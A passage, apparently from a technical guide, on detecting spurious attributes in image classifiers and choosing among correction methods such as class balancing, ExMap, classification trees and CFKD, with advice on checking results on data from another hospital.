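Here the first task is to find the attribute, because the remaining problem, labeling it, is easier. Candidates can come from SpRAy's clusters, the images that a classifier gets wrong, the two branches of a classification tree, or a small batch of counterfactuals. Looking at 50 counterfactuals is far less work than judging 4,000, and if one in ten changes the watermark instead of the mouth, a person who looks at 50 has only a 0.5% chance of seeing no such change.

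If no name emerges, class balancing comes first, since it takes no extra work and is the baseline other methods have to beat. ExMap or the trees are the next step when the minority groups have hundreds of images. The trees are a poor fit for very small groups. Garg and colleagues merge any hard branch with fewer than 20 training images, so a branch containing a group of eight would stay separate only if it also held at least 12 other images.

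CFKD suits small image datasets with two classes when an expert has time for thousands of judgments and a generator can reproduce the images. It is the only one of these methods that still works when the spurious attribute matches the class in every training image.

If the project can't identify the attribute, it can't measure worst-group accuracy across the groups that attribute defines, and the correction may weaken a feature the classifier should use. An expert should check what changed, for example by comparing heatmaps from before and after the correction, and the project should test the classifier on images from another source, such as a different hospital. If the correction lowers accuracy there, the uncorrected model may be the better choice.
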